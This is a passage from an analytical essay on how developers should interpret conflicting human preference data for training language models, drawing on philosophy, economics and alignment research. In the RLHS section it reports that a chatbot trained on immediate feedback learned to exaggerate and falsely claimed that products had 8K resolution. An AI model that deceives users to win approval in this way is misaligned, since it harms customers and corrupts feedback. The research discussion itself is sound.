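Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Suppose a developer gives some raters more time, and the shares choosing x under the two orders move from 60% and 45% to 55% and 48%. Now 48% always choose x, 45% always choose y and 7% follow the order. Of the eight percentage points who stopped following the order, three now always choose x and five always choose y. So 37.5% of that group prefer x, compared with 53% of the raters who were consistent from the start.

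The calculation works only if the extra time does not change preferences. With model outputs, more time may let raters check the facts and change their minds about which answer is better.

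## The view that the true preference is the informed and considered one

If a rater changes their mind after checking the facts, the later judgement seems the better guide to what they want. Some philosophers and economists generalise from such cases and treat a person's true preference as the one they would have if they were informed and had thought it over. On this view, when two ways of asking produce conflicting answers, at least one answer differs from the true preference.

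### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, including behaviour that rests on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought society should satisfy true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those based on envy or sadism.

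Philosophers have developed similar ideas, known as full-information accounts, to explain what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which someone thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Peter Railton revised this approach in *Facts and Values* (1986) by asking what the fully informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. A rater who knew all of medicine would not need an answer that explains a dose in simple terms, but might still want an ordinary patient to get one.

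Suppose a rater scores two answers about a medicine separately, giving a 6 to a long one with the wrong dose and a 5 to a short, correct one. Seeing them together, the rater notices that the doses differ, looks up the right one and picks the short answer. Harsanyi would go by what the rater chooses when they know the dose. Brandt would ask whether they would still like the long answer after thinking vividly about what the wrong dose could do. Railton would ask what the informed rater would want an uninformed one to prefer. All three would presumably favor the choice made in the comparison, but only because the rater happened to learn the dose then. If the rater had looked it up while scoring the answers separately, the separate scores would count instead.

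In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, lists informed preferences as one of six possible targets for a model. Each target would lead a developer to treat the conflict differently.

| Target | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions (what the person literally asks for) | Check which answer does what the prompt says |
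| Intentions (what the person meant) | Check which answer gives the user what they were after, here a dose they can safely take |
| Revealed preferences (what behaviour shows) | Keep both judgements as evidence, with no reason to trust either more |
| Informed preferences | Tell the rater the right dose and ask again |
| Interests (what is objectively good for the person) | Choose the answer that is safer for the patient, whatever the rater thinks |
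| Values (what is morally right) | Apply a moral standard, such as a duty not to mislead patients |

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than settling on informed preferences. Others have also proposed dropping preferences as the target.

### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the idealising view much further. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is for the box with the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had matured together and were more like the people they wish they were. It should then act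 on the wishes that agree.

Three measures limit how far the AI should trust such an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Telling a rater the right dose is a short step, and giving them a medical education is a longer one.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If small accidents decide what the person ends up wanting, the spread is large.
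- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one and would complain if they didn't.

A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the result is not a majority vote. Where spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open.

Nobody knows how to carry out such a calculation. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, and human values may not converge in the way it requires. Yudkowsky also warned that people who want to help a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are too unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere. That warning applies to ordinary developers too, but they can still give raters a missing fact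 while respecting this limit.

### Asking after the result is known

Developers can elicit more informed preferences by giving raters more time, sources and criticism. They can also ask users to rate an answer after acting on it. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up usually do so before they have acted on the answer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested feedback given in hindsight. In their main task, a chatbot advised a customer on three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about the features. Customers who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and those who bought a product that didn't meet the requirement got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

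An AI judge played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either straight after the decision to buy or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024, on 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to please customers by exaggerating. In one conversation it claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together.

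Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, assigning each person at random to one of the two versions. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
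|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew how their purchases had turned out. Once they knew, the ratings differed by more than a point on a five-point scale, although the scale and the service had not changed. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

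Liang and colleagues attribute the result to what training rewards. An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. A simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so lying earns less reward. They argue that simulation keeps this advantage even when it is somewhat inaccurate, as long as its errors are independent of what the chatbot told the customer.

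The study gives good evidence that raters can lack a fact that would change their judgement, and that training on their uninformed judgements can teach a model to exploit their ignorance. It is less informative about conflicts between ratings and comparisons, because it didn't ask people to judge in both formats. A direct test would collect ratings and comparisons before raters learn the outcome, and again afterwards. If missing facts cause the conflicts, most of them should disappear once raters know the outcome.

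Hindsight also depends on which outcomes someone chooses to reveal. Participants learned whether their product met the requirement but not whether a cheaper one would have met it, so a customer who overpaid could remain satisfied. Outcomes can also mislead, since a person who follows sound advice and has bad luck may rate the advice poorly.

Above all, the experimenters gave participants their requirements, so everyone could agree on what counted as a mistake. This resembles Fred's search for the diamond. Many requests to language models have no answer that everyone would agree is correct. For example, a tenant might ask for a letter telling their landlord that they are moving out early. A rater might give a thorough, dry letter a 6 and a short, warm one a 5, but pick the short one when the two appear together. Both letters are accurate, and there may be no missing fact that would settle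 the conflict between the scores and the choice.

### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same difficulty when they try to work out what people would choose without their biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification" and argue that it rests on an implausible picture of the mind. In this picture, each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and the economist's job is to work out what the inner agent prefers.

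In one of their examples, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and said what prices they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Being told the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

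A defender of this view might answer that people's preferences would be consistent if they reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever of cake or fruit his cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but has complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

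If those facts don't determine which is better overall, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is in front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do. Preferences can therefore depend on context even when the reasoning is free of errors. A perfectly informed rater could likewise, without making any mistake, find the warm letter more appealing when it is shown next to the dry one.

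Infante and colleagues also consider whether the inner agent could be "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists contrast with fast, automatic "System 1". They doubt it because System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to support System 1 when the latter runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

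They don't reject every correction. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to treat paying more as a mistake. A rater who unknowingly approves a wrong dose is in a similar position.

Defenders of purification need not assume an inner agent. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that purified preferences are better understood as the ones a person should have, given their wants and commitments, and would have if they were rational. These preferences need not already exist in the person's mind. If a rater says accuracy matters most but picks an answer with the wrong dose, and regrets it on learning the right one, a developer has good evidence for a correction without assuming an inner agent. In an earlier paper, Thoma (2021) argued that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can also withstand the criticism if economists rethink its foundations.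 Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, continued to defend the criticism as it applies to most economists who use psychology to judge what is good for people.

Thoma's reply answers the psychological objection, since a standard for correcting preferences need not describe a mechanism in the brain. But it does not show that the standard picks out a single preference, and Thoma herself argues that it often doesn't. Someone choosing a flat may care about size, commuting time, nature and taste without having settled how much each matters. They may prefer a small, tasteful flat near work one day and a large, tacky one near the countryside the next. Even if rationality requires them to settle on one ranking and keep to it, it may be that neither their existing wants nor the rules of rationality determine which.

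The "precision fallacy" is to conclude that because people ought to have precise preferences, an observer can already measure what those preferences would be. In the earlier example of accuracy and readability, a rater who gave accuracy any fixed weight would be consistent, but which answer the rater preferred would depend on the weight.

An analyst who corrects preferences anyway has to rely on some further assumption. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier of two foods, even where their actual interests are compatible with either. A developer who assumes that raters really prefer caution or thoroughness is making a similar assumption. Thoma proposes either accepting incomplete rankings, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or bringing in other values openly and under democratic control.

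### Reflection that ends in different places

More thought might fill the gaps, but the result may depend on the order in which a person thinks about things. Yudkowsky himself raised this problem, imagining that Fred came from a people who had never heard of AI and spent years learning enough to design one. Different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

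Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite two studies. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational and then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds. In 1983, Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found that people's assessments of their own values can vary with the order of the questions.

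When raters read criticism before they judge, query theory predicts that the first criticism will make it harder for them to think of points on the other side. A developer could test this by showing half the raters the criticism of letter A first and the other half the criticism of letter B first. Both groups would end up with the same information. If 65% of the first group and 45% of the second then chose B, there would be no single informed preference, at least for this amount of reflection. If the gap closed as raters read and discussed more, the idealising view would gain support.

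Someone who holds this view could count only the preferences that a person would reach under every reasonable order of reflection. This applies the rule of agreement across formats to ways of thinking instead of ways of asking, and it would also leave some pairs of outputs unranked. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly leaves options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge.

### Many motives for the same behaviour

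Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more general problem. They consider a learner that observes a person and tries to infer what the person wants, and they split the person into two parts. The reward R represents what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skill, carelessness and bias. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

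p(R) = π

The learner can at best observe the policy π, and has to recover both the planner p and the reward R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Their argument that this doesn't help has four steps:

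1. Any pair that fits can generate π by applying the planner to the reward, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A few absurd pairs can be written by adding very little to the program for π, so they are close to the shortest possible.
3. A sensible pair needs more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for wine or for chocolate. It is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones.
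4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and the program about as long. A person who pursues what they want behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

They prove the second and fourth steps for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, but argue for the third only informally.

The rater who read the letters to the landlord gave A a 6 and B a 5, but favoured B when comparing them. All five descriptions below predict these answers.

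| What the rater wants | How this becomes an answer |
|---|---|
| A is worth 6 and B is worth 5 | Ratings are accurate, but comparisons add 2 points to the warmer letter |
| A is worth 4 and B is worth 5 | Comparisons are accurate, but ratings add 2 points to the longer letter |
| Nothing | The rater gives these answers whatever they want |
| To give exactly these answers | The rater always does what they most want |
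| To avoid giving exactly these answers | The rater always does what they least want |

The first description attributes the bias to comparisons and the second attributes it to ratings. They are equally simple, and both need more detail than the third. Training on the first would teach the model to write letters like A, while training on the second would teach it to write letters like B.

Considered judgements have the same problem, because the policy also includes what the rater would say after an hour's thought. If the rater still picks B, someone who favours the first description can add that long reflection also makes the rater pick warm letters. The result doesn't refute the idealising view, but it shows that trusting informed and careful judgements requires an assumption about when people make mistakes, and the judgements themselves can't establish that assumption.

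Looking at how a person decides can help identify their preference, but it also requires assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which, but only if they knew what its parts meant. Similarly, a developer can learn something about how raters decide by recording whether they open a source or reread an answer, but must still interpret that behaviour.

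### Assumptions that would break the tie

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they share what the two call normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient. Several would decide between the letters:

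- Length alone does not make a letter better. If ratings rise with length when nothing else changes, the ratings contain the error. Correcting it could put B ahead.
- A letter is as good as it seems to someone who sees no alternative. Any appeal that B gains from appearing next to A is then an error, and A is better.
- People make the fewest mistakes when they are informed, calm and unhurried. The developer should ask again under those conditions and accept the answer.
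- Later regret is a sign of a mistake. The developer should ask tenants after their landlords have replied, and trust whichever format better predicted what they say.

The third assumption is the idealising view itself, and the fourth underlies hindsight feedback.

Another approach is to have people state their principles. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) recommend training models on explicit rules instead of observed behaviour, because people are better at defining rational rules than at following them. They cite a 2024 study in which people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey.

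Consistency alone would not determine which letter to prefer, since always preferring A is as consistent as always preferring B. The rule would have to specify which qualities matter more, such as "thoroughness matters more than warmth in a legal notice". Developers already write such rules into constitutions and rubrics. But if they ask raters to supply the rules, their answers may again depend on the order and wording of the questions.

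## The view that preferences are evidence for something else

Constitutions and rubrics describe what makes an answer good rather than what people prefer. Some writers think this is the right approach because a model should learn the values and norms behind people's preferences. Those preferences, raw or idealised, are only evidence of the values and norms. On this view, a developer who gets conflicting preferences from different question formats has to decide what the raters' answers are evidence of and which format provides better evidence of it, since there is no true preference to find.

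### From preferences to the reasons behind them

The fullest case for this view comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and aims to build models that satisfy them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A preference puts two options in order but does not record why.
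2. People prefer things for reasons, and many of those reasons involve values such as honesty, humour or health.
3. Preferences are therefore built from values, norms and reasons. They can change with the context, and without the reasons nobody can predict how they will extend to new cases.
4. Some preferences form under addiction or oppression. A list of preferences doesn't show which ones these are, so deciding which to satisfy requires a further standard.
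5. A model should learn that standard, using preferences as information about it.

The third step would not be enough by itself, because people also base their votes on reasons, and an election still counts the votes. The fourth step matters more because it gives a reason not to take every preference at face value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences solve part of the problem, but people's preferences also change in ways that new information doesn't explain. Someone may practise an art to learn to appreciate it, and their later taste isn't necessarily better informed than their earlier one. A developer who wants to know which taste to serve can't find out by giving the person more information.

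They suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values against each other where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the second stage fails, as it might for someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A reward model that assigns one score to each option can't represent that failure.

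### Good of its kind, or preferred overall

A vegetarian can recognise an excellent steak recipe and still prefer a different recipe, all things considered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters in RLHF mostly judge responses by a standard for assistants, which may differ from what the raters themselves want as users. Developers typically ask them how well a response follows the instructions, or whether it is helpful and harmless. So in practice RLHF already trains models to meet the standards of a role, even though developers describe it as training on human preferences.

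Confusing the two kinds of judgement can lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This is evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate the stories once the law and the writers' interests are also considered.

The distinction could explain some of the conflicts between ratings and comparisons, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't apply it to them. The rater who scored the thorough, dry letter to the landlord higher but chose the short, warm one may have answered two different questions, and both answers could be right. When scoring a single letter, the rater had little to judge it by except the request, and may have checked whether it gave the moving date and the new address. When choosing between two adequate letters, the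 rater may have asked which they would rather send.

The two answers about peeling oranges in the 2023 experiment fit this explanation, although the wording there did not prompt raters to make different kinds of judgement. A test would vary the wording and the format independently. One group of raters would score how well each letter serves its purpose, and another would score how much they would like to send it. Two more groups would answer the same questions by comparing letters. If the explanation is right, most of the conflict should disappear when raters are clearly asked the same question in both formats.

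The best response by the standards of a role can also be one that neither format offered. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant knows that it may not know what a person values, and does not pretend to know which option is best when the choice is hard. For the tenant, the best response might be to ask how friendly they are with their landlord, or to supply both letters. The developer could use cases where the formats conflict to find requests where the model should ask before answering.

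### Three roles for raters

The designers' reason for asking for a judgement also affects what it is evidence of. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they give the designers reasons to believe something about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they represent the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

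| Role | Whom to choose as raters | How to check their work |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with each other |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement, because disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure |
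| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement with each other or with the designers |

Coyne does not analyse conflicts between formats, so what such a conflict means in each role is an inference from Coyne's account.

When raters are used to extend the designers' judgement and two formats give conflicting preferences, at least one format has failed to reproduce that judgement. The designers can judge a sample of the conflicting pairs themselves and keep the format that matches them more often. Coyne says designers in this role have no reason not to overrule their raters. But the designers must also use some format to judge the sample. If they too score the dry letter higher and then choose the warm one, they have no single judgement for the raters to extend.

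When the raters provide evidence about a fact, the conflict is a question of accuracy, and the developer can test both formats on pairs where the right answer is known. Suppose ratings identify the answer with the correct dose 70% of the time and comparisons 85% of the time, with independent errors. When the two conflict, the chance that the comparison is right is

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71

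More raters will help only if the format doesn't mislead most of them. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each person judges independently and is right more than half the time. If 25 raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time. If a format makes a confident falsehood so attractive that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

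Evidence about a community's views is harder to test. If 60% of a representative sample call a joke offensive when they see it alone, but 40% do when they see it beside a cruder one, the community may have no settled view that either figure could match. The developer could check which figure better predicts how people react when they encounter the joke in practice, but this works only if the developer's purpose is to predict that reaction.

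When preferences serve as an authority, two formats can give conflicting results without either having missed a correct answer. The conflict then raises a question of fair procedure, as ballot design does. If candidates gain votes by being listed first, officials can rotate the order of the names without knowing whom each voter prefers. Ratings and comparisons can also act as different voting rules, since only ratings let two raters' strong preference outweigh eight raters' slight one. Someone has to decide whether strength of preference should count, and measuring preferences more accurately can't settle that question.

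A fair procedure would also require the developer to choose the format before seeing the results. A developer who collected preferences in both formats and kept the more convenient results would be making the decision while attributing it to the raters. Coyne calls the general problem misattribution, in which a company describes its raters as independent experts or representatives but keeps much of the control, so that responsibility for harm appears to move to the raters.

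### Which role fits which question

Coyne argues that the raters' role should depend on the standard for judging the answer. Raters should supply evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is correct, and about community standards, such as whether a word is offensive. For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends giving raters the authority to decide, because reasonable people disagree and the public has a stake in the outcome. Designers can choose the tone because they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds, though raters may know more about what customers like.

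Some roles conflict with each other. A developer can't give raters independent authority while removing those who disagree with the company. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

Coyne therefore recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a suitable role for the raters on each. This would prevent some conflicts, since a rater would no longer have to combine accuracy, tone and offensiveness into one verdict. As with rubrics, someone would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets. Coyne suggests that this decision is also a question for extension, evidence or authority.

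### Targets set by stated axioms

Another reason Rodemann and colleagues prefer explicit rules, or axioms, to observed behaviour is that many errors in behavioural data don't shrink as the sample grows. If the people who agree to rate outputs differ from those who use the model, or if raters tend to pick the first option, another million comparisons will contain the same bias. The data may also reflect earlier models, since people who have grown used to a chatbot's answers may judge new ones by them.

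Their main example of an axiom is transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People who agree with this rule still often violate it, especially when they face many options. Rodemann and colleagues describe a procedure that prevents violations. After each answer, the developer works out which other preferences follow by transitivity and doesn't ask about those pairs. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, these four answers settle all ten pairs.

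The procedure guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking may depend on the order of the questions. If a rater would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, the procedure would stop after two of these comparisons, and the ranking would depend on which two came first.

| Pairs the developer asks about | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A and B, then B and C | A, B, C |
| B and C, then C and A | B, C, A |
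| C and A, then A and B | C, A, B |

Each ranking satisfies the axiom, so the developer never learns that the rater's choices are circular. Consistency also doesn't settle a conflict between formats, as in the example of the two letters.

Rodemann and colleagues support their case by comparing two methods for choosing each next word in text generated by GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. One automatic measure, based on how closely the texts resembled human writing, scored the first method higher, by 87 to 83. Another, based on the stated criteria of coherence and variety, scored the second method higher, by 90 to 82. Human evaluators also preferred the second method, with 66% favouring it for coherence.

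The result shows that imitating human writing can be a worse target than meeting sensible criteria, but not that stated criteria are a better target than preferences, because the researchers used human choices to decide which measure was right. Rodemann and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that learning from human judgements can work well for a clearly defined task, such as summarising a text.

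### Governing how preferences form during use

The views so far treat raters' answers as evidence of something that asking does not change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question this assumption too. They describe preferences as having several layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values, all of which can change through interaction, including interaction with AI. On this view, asking about a preference influences it, so developers should govern how models shape preferences over time.

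Their model follows five things through time: the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ, the person's beliefs b, the model's action a, and the interaction structure m, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The format of a question belongs to m. What happens next depends on all five:

(x, θ, b at time t + 1) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t)

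In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is a fixed target. Here the person's preferences are part of what the system changes, so a system could raise its score by making people easier to please. Kanwal and Tran would let it pursue an estimate of the person's well-being only within five constraints:

- The layers of a person's preferences should not come into lasting conflict with each other.
- The person should still endorse the outcome later.
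- The system should change the person's preferences only to a limited extent.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences with a baseline, such as how they would have developed with little intervention. It limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose an assistant leads someone to care less about accuracy, so that the weight they give it falls 0.02 further below the baseline each month. After six months the gap is 0.12, and the monthly gaps add up to 0.42. This would be within a limit of 0.15 on the gap but would exceed a limit of 0.3 on the sum.

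The proposal is better suited to assistants that people use for years than to paid raters who judge an output once. Applied to question formats, it would have a developer consider how repeated questions affect users. If an app asks after every reply whether the user liked it, users may come to judge replies by how pleasant they are to read. Asking a week later whether the advice worked might encourage a different standard. Kanwal and Tran present no experiment on this, and leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

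The choice of baseline shows how much the framework depends on prior judgements about what is good. Using how a person would develop without intervention as the baseline helps prevent manipulation, but it would protect an addiction as firmly as a considered commitment. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They still give preferences a role, since their idea of well-being includes satisfying them.

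### Principles have to be elicited too

If developers learn values by asking people about them, format effects should return, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people online comments and photographs of clothing, meals and dogs. One group said whether each item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Another group saw a rule against those features and said whether each item broke it. Because an item broke the rule exactly when it had one of the features, the two groups should have identified the same violations.

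The people who judged the rule found fewer violations. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Twenty people in each group judged every item. The gap remained when the first group also learned the context, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". People may be reluctant to accuse someone of breaking a rule, or may allow for exceptions the rule doesn't mention. Either way, a developer who wanted to learn the norm would get a different one from each question.

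Written principles have similar problems. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of a series of value-laden prompts. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In a follow-up with new answers, scores based on these criteria predicted a little over 60% of individual choices between two answers and about 75% of the crowd's ordering. Chance would give 50% in both cases, so the criteria captured part of what people cared about.

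Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's responses or missed concerns that mattered to them. The criteria could also conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also favoured including relevant Islamic context. Neither criterion appeared in a shorter list meant to contain only compatible ones. Participants ranked the answers before considering the criteria, and the opposite order might have produced different principles.

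One reply is that corrected preferences depend on outside norms as well. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so a developer needs some theory of value to decide which ones to ask about. For example, to learn whether someone values integrity, the developer has to know that a conflict between truth and kindness would be a good test.

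This shows that both sides have the problem, but not that it is smaller for principles. A better reply is that people can examine a principle more fully than a click. If one group writes "be thorough" and another writes "be brief", each can explain when its principle applies, and they may agree that legal notices should be thorough. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI uses public feedback to help revise the Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave. But putting values into words isn't enough. Edelman and colleagues warn that vague text can be captured by political slogans and can fail in new situations. They propose more structured models of values, which they say are still mostly theoretical.

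The objection also doesn't establish that preferences are the right target. When two thermometers disagree, no one concludes that the readings matter rather than the temperature. But this comparison assumes that a norm exists apart from people's answers, as temperature exists apart from the readings. That assumption is plausible for a duty not to mislead patients, but less so for a community's sense of which jokes are offensive. A useful experiment would ask the same people about outputs and about principles, each in two formats, and compare how often their answers reversed.

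### Who decides what the preferences are evidence of

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had collected input from more than 1,000 people and turned some of their disagreements with the Model Spec into proposals for internal review. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". In Coyne's terms, the participants seem to have supplied evidence, and the company kept the authority to decide what followed from it.

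A more precise account of values would not remove the need for such decisions. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes describing a group's norms from endorsing them, because existing norms may exclude or harm people. Social science can clarify whose norms a developer has measured, but it can't determine which norms should govern a model.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines an argument that the public has a claim to decide which norms an AI system follows. Building norms into an AI system can coerce the people it constrains, and coercion needs a justification. If nobody can be sure which norms are correct, a developer can't justify the coercion by appealing to the correct ones, but a democratic procedure might justify it. However, a developer could also use a decision rule designed for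 moral uncertainty, which weights each moral view and chooses the option that does best overall. Supporters of the democratic approach therefore have to show what is wrong with such rules.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate standards for it. They expect this to be easier than agreeing how to compare everyone's preferences on one scale. If people can't agree and the system has little effect on others, each group could use its own standards. If it does affect others, they hope people will agree at least on minimum safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if asked, but then someone has to predict what they would agree to, which brings back the difficulties of idealised preferences.

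Defenders of preferences face the same objection, because someone also has to choose the raters, the format and the way to combine the answers. But a company using preferences can more easily present these choices as technical.

### The risk of paternalism

A developer who treats people's stated preferences only as evidence may feel entitled to overrule them. Coyne sees a risk of elitism and paternalism when raters merely extend the judgement of a few designers. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI meant to support human flourishing, raises but leaves open the questions of when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

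One way to limit the risk is to set only minimum standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes an objective floor for model behavior, with wide room for different values above it. It accepts that the floor would rule out many preferences that people have. A smaller set of rules imposes less but can resolve fewer conflicts between formats. For example, a ban on false medical claims would decide between the two answers about a dose, but not between the two letters.

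Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reply that, although preferences should not define what counts as a good assistant, a good assistant still has to learn and respect what each user wants, just as a good waiter has to bring what the customer ordered. Training directly on raters' preferences can be less respectful of the user. If most raters like warm letters, the model may write a warm one for a tenant who asked for a blunt one.

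This answers the objection in most cases, because only other people's preferences are set aside, not the user's own. It is less convincing when the standard conflicts with what an informed user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and might refuse to help. Protecting other people is easier to justify than protecting users from themselves. If the tenant knows that a blunt letter could lose them a good reference and still wants to send it, whoever wrote the standard has to decide whether the assistant should warn the tenant, soften the letter or write it as asked.

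## Whether raters give the same answer to the same question twice

If raters contradict themselves as often when asked twice in one format as when asked once in each of two formats, ordinary inconsistency could explain the conflicts between formats. Few preference datasets contain the repeated answers needed to check this, because developers rarely pay someone to judge the same output again. Most of the evidence therefore comes from accidental repeats and near-repeats in data collected for other purposes.

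### Near-repeats in two datasets

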